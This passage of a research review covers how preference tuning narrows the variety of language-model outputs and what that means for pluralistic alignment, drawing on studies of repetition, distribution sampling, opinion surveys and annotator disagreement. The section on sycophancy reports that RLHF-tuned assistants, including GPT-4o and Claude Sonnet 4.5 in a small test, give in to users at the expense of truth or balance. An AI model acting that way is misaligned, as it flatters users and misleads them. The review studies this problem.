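The most widely discussed evidence for repetition comes from Jiang and colleagues. They gave 100 of their open-ended prompts to 25 models and collected 50 replies to each prompt from each model, at temperature 1. They then converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. For 79% of the model-prompt pairs, the replies had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

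Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share training data or train on other models' outputs, but leave the cause open.

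Jiang and colleagues compared six reward models with 25 people's ratings of each answer and found that the models matched the ratings less well when answers were close in quality or people disagreed. They conclude that reward models fail to treat equally good answers as equal, and that training therefore overvalues one of them.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Any imperfect predictor will match the ratings less well when the ratings are close together, even if its errors haven't grown, just as a thermometer that is sometimes off by two degrees will follow the seasons closely but rank ten mild afternoons badly. The size of the gaps between scores is better evidence. In the study of divided annotators described earlier, the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers was 85% as large in the most disputed pairs as in pairs where no annotator opposed the majority.

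Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the paper in September 2026 and objected to its baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible replies to the same prompt will be more alike than that because they share a topic and a format. A fairer baseline is pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

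The researchers built this baseline from the original replies, sorting them into ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model read them. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with the language model. The original figures in the table come from min-p decoding, a sampling method designed to increase variety:

| Pairs of replies to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
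|---|---|---|
| One model's replies, as originally reported | 81% | 61% |
| Replies with different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Replies with different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore normal for two different ideas. But replies from one model exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as replies with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real. Their baseline also consists of model replies, so it includes any style that the models share.

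Schaeffer and colleagues also reject how the paper describes its best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers. In replies from 43 models, which the original team shared, 90% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, so one metaphor dominated and weaving was only one of a long tail of others. This makes the models even more repetitive on this prompt than two equal clusters would suggest. Time also produced less variety within each model than any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

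Neither team knows how varied people's replies would be. Comparing time to a river is an ancient metaphor, and people asked the same question might mostly use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human replies but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a human baseline, the 90% could come from narrowing in training or from a cliché that the models learned from people.

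Rewording the request helped a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among replies that a language model could sort into ideas, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not check whether the metaphors were good.

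### Describing a distribution but not sampling from it

Requests for random choices don't need a human baseline, because the correct distribution is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. In 200 calls, it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Asked for a number from 1 to 5 with equal chances, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. On five uneven distributions, it gave one answer in at least 98% of calls.

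GPT-4o also favoured certain numbers when the request gave no percentages. It returned 42 in 78% of calls for a random integer from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls for one from 1 to 10. When it was told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature cannot fix this. On some of these tasks, the log-probabilities of GPT-4o's two most likely answers differed by more than 14, which makes the first answer over a million times as likely as the second. Sampling divides that difference by the temperature. A 70-to-30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 16.5. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, which would still leave the first answer about 1,100 times as likely.

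When the researchers instead asked for a list of answers or the probability of each, the model matched the target distribution almost exactly. The error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match, was 0.03 for these descriptions and 0.52 for separate calls. The request stated the target distribution, so describing it took little more than copying.

A test with opinion surveys was harder because the model had to supply the distribution of answers itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and had GPT-4o answer as 100 invented people, each described by six traits such as age, income and party. In a smaller test, they ran each pairing of a person and a question 50 times, and 57% of the pairings produced the same answer every time. A real person would often be as consistent, but each description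 stands for a whole group of people who disagree. Combining the imitated answers gave an error of 0.46 against the real surveys, while asking GPT-4o once for the distribution gave 0.22. This fits the findings on verbalized sampling, in which models wrote varied lists of jokes but kept telling the same joke when asked for one at a time.

Jang and colleagues then compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on five distributions:

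| Model | Error before tuning | Error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's error more than doubled, although public descriptions of its tuning mention only supervised fine-tuning. Text-davinci-002 showed the same pattern, but the models here can be compared with their pretrained versions. Further pretraining did no damage. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, mainly for programming, had an error of 0.17. Tuning did not make everything worse, since the tuned Llama model handled the 70-to-30 choice better than the pretrained one. All three pretrained models already did badly on the two uneven distributions with five options, and tuning made this weakness worse.

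Jang and colleagues found that the error for OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, rose with each training stage, from 0.236 in the pretrained model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

One explanation is that training scores each reply on its own, as OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT did. An annotator who sees the answer 42 once has no reason to mark it down, even if the model gives that answer every time.

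### Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied

Skobelev and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning is not biased towards repetition. They measure the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more repetitive than people. If people split sixty to forty over the coffee jokes, two of them agree 52% of the time. A model that always tells joke A always matches itself and has a ratio of 1.9. A model that tells each joke half the time has a ratio of 0.96, which means it is slightly more varied than people.

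Training on a limited sample can push the ratio either way. Suppose people are evenly split, and one model learns a 60-to-40 split from its sample while another learns 40 to 60. The average is correct, but each model repeats itself slightly more than people do. A model that starts with its guesses spread too evenly repeats itself too little until it learns which answers people favour. The gap between the model's and people's chances of giving matching answers is provably no larger than the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. Enough data from the right people should therefore bring the ratio close to 1.

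The tests used three large opinion surveys and four small instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the human level, but training on a small number of survey answers made it much more repetitive, and its ratio reached 2.2 on one survey. After training on about 3,000 answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

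The results for programming were more mixed before fine-tuning. Compared with people's accepted solutions to the same problems, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

Some of the extra variety in the Qwen models' programs may have come from mistakes, because those programs only had to be valid Python, whereas the human solutions had all passed the tests. The clearest case of training itself leaving a model too varied comes from a simulation in which very small models learned an artificial language from scratch with little data. Skobelev and colleagues' work is therefore better evidence that the right demonstrations can restore variety than that fine-tuning often produces too much of it.

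Their results fit those for Olmo 3. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the spread of its demonstrations. The Think models copied two teachers and became narrow, while the survey models copied thousands of people and became about as varied as those people.

### How much each cause contributes

The stage-by-stage results allow a rough division. This table shows each stage's share of the total change between the pretrained model and the final one, calculated from the figures above. The Olmo 3 rows refer to lost variety in meaning and the OLMo-2 row to the growing error on stated distributions:

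| Model | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| OLMo-2 | 41% | 44% | 15% |

On these figures, preference training accounts for between almost none and a little under half of the change. The share depends heavily on the earlier training stages, because a stage cannot remove variety that is already gone. If DPO had come first in the Think models' training, it might have removed much more variety.

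The table concerns preference data more than reward models, since DPO uses no reward model and the rewards in the last column came from programs that checked the answers. Of these experiments, only Kirk and colleagues' used a reward model trained on human comparisons, and training with it reduced variety in summaries but not in instruction following. This is evidence that reward models can cause narrowing, but they are clearly not its only cause.

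The division may also understate the influence of preferences, because developers often take demonstrations from models already trained on preferences. The Instruct models learned partly from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If training with a reward model had led GPT-4 to tell joke A, a model trained on GPT-4's jokes would learn joke A too, and this would appear in the table as an effect of supervised fine-tuning.

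Decoding settings contribute less to repetition. A low temperature makes it worse. At 0.6, which Karouzos and colleagues used, a 60-to-40 choice between two tokens becomes about 66 to 34, and at 0 the model always picks the more likely token. But text-davinci-002 and GPT-4o repeated themselves even at temperature 1, where decoding doesn't sharpen the probabilities. Higher temperatures produced nonsense before variety, and min-p decoding left most replies alike. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the min-p result is weak evidence about decoding in general, because their reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no gain in variety over simpler methods.

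## What this means for pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. Whether a single top-scored answer can do that depends on what those people need from it. They lose little if a model tells them all the same coffee joke, but if it gives everyone the same side of a political dispute, it can leave a large minority without an answer they can use.

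### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, start by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has some evidence behind it but not enough to settle the matter, or has the support of a sizeable part of the population. The researchers then define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

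- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, as a set or combined in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

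Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. The last column of the table below adds whether a model that always gives its top-scored answer could pass.

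| Kind of pluralism | What the model should do | Can one top-scored answer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Set out all three positions | Yes, if annotators reward replies that cover all three |
| Steerable | Put access for people with limited mobility first, when asked to | Yes, with a different top-scored answer for each viewpoint |
| Distributional | Take the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers | No, unless the whole population agrees |

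A model that always argued for a broad expansion would have to change half of its answers to match the population, while one that always listed the three positions would have to change all of them, because it would never take a position. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to meet both the Overton and the distributional standard.

Training prevents distributional pluralism because it favours the top score so strongly, not because the reward model uses scores. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier income inequality example, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, about 99.4% of the model's answers would support a broad expansion, although only 50% of people want one. Soft preference learning, which gives variety its own weight in training, is one way to bring the model's answers closer to the share of people who hold each view.

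Overton pluralism is the easiest of the three to combine with ordinary preference training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that the two are already compatible, since long chat replies usually mention a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their outputs.

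Annotators may not reward replies that present a range of reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues expect RLHF to encourage such replies only to the extent that users like them, and note that people tend to prefer assertive answers. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one, which journalists call false balance.

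### How far tuned models are from real populations

The same researchers tested whether tuning moves models away from the people they might represent. They gave pretrained and tuned models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with those of people in several countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match:

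| Model | Distance from Americans, before and after tuning | Distance from Japanese respondents, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43, then 0.56 | 0.47, then 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37, then 0.53 | 0.40, then 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36, then 0.52 | 0.33, then 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40, then 0.42 | 0.42, then 0.43 |

All four pretrained models were already further from Americans than Japanese respondents were (a distance of 0.26), and tuning widened the gap. On a personality questionnaire, tuning also moved most of the models away from people, but GPT-3 moved closer, from 0.60 to 0.44. The researchers advise caution with the GPT-3 results because they could not confirm that the tuned version was built from the pretrained one.

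The tuned models had gone through different procedures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from preference training. But the results show that a developer who wants distributional pluralism can't get it just by undoing the tuning.

### The case for giving everyone the same answer

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that mode collapse is sometimes useful. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time.

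If a model is 90% confident that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and that confidence is accurate, always replying "yes" is right 90% of the time. Sampling the reply in proportion to the model's confidence is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Replying "probably" is better than either, because the user also learns how far to trust the answer.

This argument applies to uncertainty about a fact. If 90% of people prefer one policy, the other 10% are not wrong about some hidden fact, so "probably" is not a sensible reply. The nearest equivalent is to tell the user that most people favour the policy and 10% do not. A model can give every user this reply, and models are better suited to it than to random sampling. GPT-4o, for example, described opinion distributions much more accurately than it reproduced them in separate answers.

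Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences, such as gender balance, are about the distribution of a model's outputs. A story about a male doctor may be good, but a model that makes every doctor a man has a fault that readers can't detect from a single story.

A second argument is consistency between users. Two customers who ask a company's assistant about its refund policy should get the same answer, and Sorensen and colleagues agree that random variation is unwelcome in customer support. Random variation also works badly for advice. If a model's answers about car-free streets matched the population's views, one person in five would hear only the case for keeping current access, and would not know that others had heard something else. Distributional pluralism makes more sense when a researcher uses a model to simulate a population, for instance to try out a survey.

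However, a model can treat users consistently while giving them different replies if it follows the same rule for everyone, such as answering from the viewpoint each user asks for.

The third argument is safety. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model that copied a population's opinions in proportion would express harmful ones as often as people hold them. They suggest first limiting such a model to reasonable answers. Safety is therefore a reason to exclude some answers, but not to choose only one of the rest.

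### The case against it

The main objection to a single reward function is that minority views disappear. Casper and colleagues argue that one function cannot represent a diverse society, because current methods treat differences between annotators as noise, so the majority's preferences win. In their example of how comparisons mislead, an evaluator always values one kind of answer at 1. The other kind is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise values it at 0. The first kind wins 60% of the comparisons, although the evaluator's own valuations of the second average 4.

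How much a minority loses depends on whether its members can accept the winning answer. Chua and colleagues' Malaysian participants often accepted several answers to the same prompt, though not much more often than by chance. The objection to favouring a single answer is weak where nearly everyone accepts the winner, as with the coffee jokes, but strong for the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, or for a Malaysian whose view on equal treatment the model never presents.

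The other objection is that one supplier's choice reaches everyone who uses its model. Users can compare assistants, as readers compare newspapers, but only if the assistants differ. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. Switching supplier may therefore do little to help a user find a view that their current assistant leaves out.

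### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of its annotators, the researchers who instructed them and the customers who wrote most of the prompts. They warned that customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a customer might want to keep users on a platform for as long as possible.

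The customers were not typical of the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards the employees' contacts. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also wrote that no one can train a system that fits everyone's preferences at once, or one whose compromises everyone would endorse.

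Ouyang and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first was to give some annotators more weight, for instance members of a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. The second was to build models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, or easily fine-tune or prompt to represent them, so that groups with different values could use different models. The second remedy is what Sorensen and colleagues called steerable pluralism two years later.

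Ouyang and colleagues also saw difficulties with conditioning a model on one group's preferences. Such a model can still affect the rest of society, someone has to decide which groups to represent, and people need a way to opt out. If developers trained it in the usual way, it would also still give each group a single answer.

### Collecting data on how people differ

To condition a model on a group, developers need to know who preferred what, and the InstructGPT training pairs did not record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records it for 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples designed to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person described their background, values and wishes for AI models in a survey, then held up to six conversations with models.

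The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their own values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at a time. The researchers gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer, whereas OpenAI had worked hard to teach its annotators one standard.

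Unlike simple comparisons, the ratings record how strongly people preferred one reply to another, but one person's 80 may be another's 60.

Survey participants disagreed about pluralism itself. They mostly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average score for aligning with values was 54, with answers spread widely above and below that.

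PRISM has limitations for studying each kind of pluralism. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which left little room to cover several views. All participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. People also wrote their own prompts, so two people's ratings may differ because they asked different questions.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that addresses some of these gaps. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the data covers Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi as well as English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so developers have more evidence about each person's tastes.

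The dataset's creators also tried to avoid showing annotators several versions of the same reply. They used negatively correlated sampling, which makes a candidate less likely if it resembles the others. They report that reward learning could recover more of people's varied preferences from these candidates.

Ten annotators can distinguish near-unanimity from an even split, but they give a poor estimate of the share of people who prefer each answer. If 60% of a population prefers one answer, a random group of ten will show a majority for it 63% of the time, a tie 20% and a majority for the other answer 17%.

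Both datasets mainly support steerable pluralism, because they link each judgement to a person. PRISM's census samples can also support distributional pluralism for two countries. The result also depends on how a developer uses the data. If the developer fits one reward model to each group and trains hard against it, each group gets its own single answer.

### Changing the annotators and the treatment of disagreement

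Ali and colleagues tested how much such choices change a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They generated the replies with a model that had no safety training, sometimes telling it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree".

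The paper reports that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. This is a difference in odds, so if women called 40% of replies toxic, men would call about 35% toxic. Conservative participants found replies more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven small models on different groups' ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on it than models trained on Black participants'.

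The last two results depend on whose idea of emotional awareness GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 replies, but the groups did not judge the models trained on their own ratings. Conservative and Black participants might have found those models more emotionally aware than the others.

The treatment of disagreement made a much larger difference. Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how far each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models:

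| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it, but part of the effect may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, while the next three methods gave at most one label for each of 1,761 replies. Judging by the overall rate of disagreement, requiring full agreement left only about 260 replies. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it used one label per reply and didn't preserve who disagreed. Majority voting therefore seems to discard useful information about how toxic a reply is, but the experiment doesn't show that training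 needs to keep dissenting judgements separate.

Reducing the five-point scale to two points also lowered the benefit, from 0.242 to 0.198, which suggests that strength of feeling matters as well.

The result weakens the claim that safety requires a single consensus, since the strictest consensus requirement produced the most toxic tuned models. But the researchers tested the models at temperature 0, where each gives one answer to a prompt. Including dissenting ratings improved that answer without adding others. The models trained on separate groups offer a limited form of steerable pluralism, with one answer per group, even though members of each group disagreed a good deal. Their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

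### Protecting the group that does worst

Another approach keeps every group's scores separate and changes how training combines them. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas with an adjustable setting for how much inequality matters. The setting ranges from favouring the answer with the highest average score to favouring the one with the highest score from the person who likes it least, which is called the max-min rule. Chua and colleagues list MaxMin-RLHF (2024), named after this rule, among several methods for training on diverse preferences.

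Suppose the three groups in the car-free streets example score each position out of 10:

| Position | Supporters of broad expansion (50%) | Supporters of exemptions (30%) | Supporters of current access (20%) | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 10 | 6 | 1 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Expand with exemptions | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Keep current access | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3.5 | 1 |

Averaging selects a broad expansion, while the max-min rule selects exemptions. The max-min choice spares the smallest group an answer it strongly dislikes but leaves the largest group somewhat less satisfied. It is still one answer for everyone, so it satisfies none of the three definitions by itself.

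The outcome changes if the max-min rule applies to each group's average score over many replies. A model that argued for exemptions in four replies out of five and for current access in the other would give the groups averages of 5, 8 and 5. The lowest average is 5, compared with 4 if the model always argued for exemptions. A max-min objective can therefore favour a mixture of answers, whereas a single answer is always enough to maximise an average score. The mixture need not match the groups' shares of the population.

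Any such rule needs scores that mean the same thing for different people, which comparisons don't provide. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that estimating each person's scores may take a great deal of data. Under the max-min rule, a small group that dislikes nearly everything can also determine the answer for everyone else.

### Showing disagreement to the user

A model can match the views of a whole population without ever showing anyone a view they don't already hold. If it agrees with each user about car-free streets, and half of users favour a broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% favour current access, its replies will have the same split and it will pass the distributional test perfectly.

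*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that assistants trained with RLHF usually fail by giving in to users. It cites evidence that these models tend to agree with users even at the expense of truth or balance. If a reply annoys a user, annotators may prefer a next reply that gives in, and the reward model then learns to score giving in highly.

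The researchers instead ask for three behaviours, which they call scoping, signalling and repair. In scoping, the assistant makes clear when the view it expresses is only one of several reasonable views. In signalling, it points out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence. In repair, it changes its position in response to a new argument or new evidence, but not because the user insists.

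A test of repair on contested questions used 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models readily moved towards the user's view and scored poorly on the quality of their reasons for changing. The paper reporting the test calls it a small-scale illustration, and newer models may behave differently. The paper also acknowledges that someone has to decide which changes of position count as principled, and that this judge will have a perspective too.

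These demands are partly compatible with a single top-scored answer. Annotators could reward replies that mark a view as one of several or mention the opposing case, just as they could reward replies that cover the range of views. Repair is harder to reward because it depends on why the model changed its position between replies, while annotators usually judge one reply at a time. A developer would also have to distinguish requests for a viewpoint from mentions of one. A steerable model should give the strongest case for car-free streets when someone asks for it, but someone who mentions supporting them while asking what the city should do hasn't requested that viewpoint.

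### Saying whose judgements count

A claim that a model is pluralistic also needs to specify a reference group. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion. A model can match a population overall but misrepresent the groups within it. In their example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model swaps these figures. The overall figure is 50% for both the people and the model, but the model is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

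Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and an identifiable group of people to measure it against. Some of the 29 tested more than one combination:

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The empty Overton cells matter most for models that give everyone the same answer, because such a model's best chance of being pluralistic is a reply that covers the range of views. None of the reviewed studies checked whether those replies include the views of particular countries or subgroups. A reply about car-free streets could present the three most common positions in a national survey and still omit the concerns of wheelchair users.

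Checking smaller groups requires more judgements from each group. If ten people judge a prompt and a researcher divides them into four groups, each group has only two or three judges, too few to show what the wider group they come from considers reasonable.
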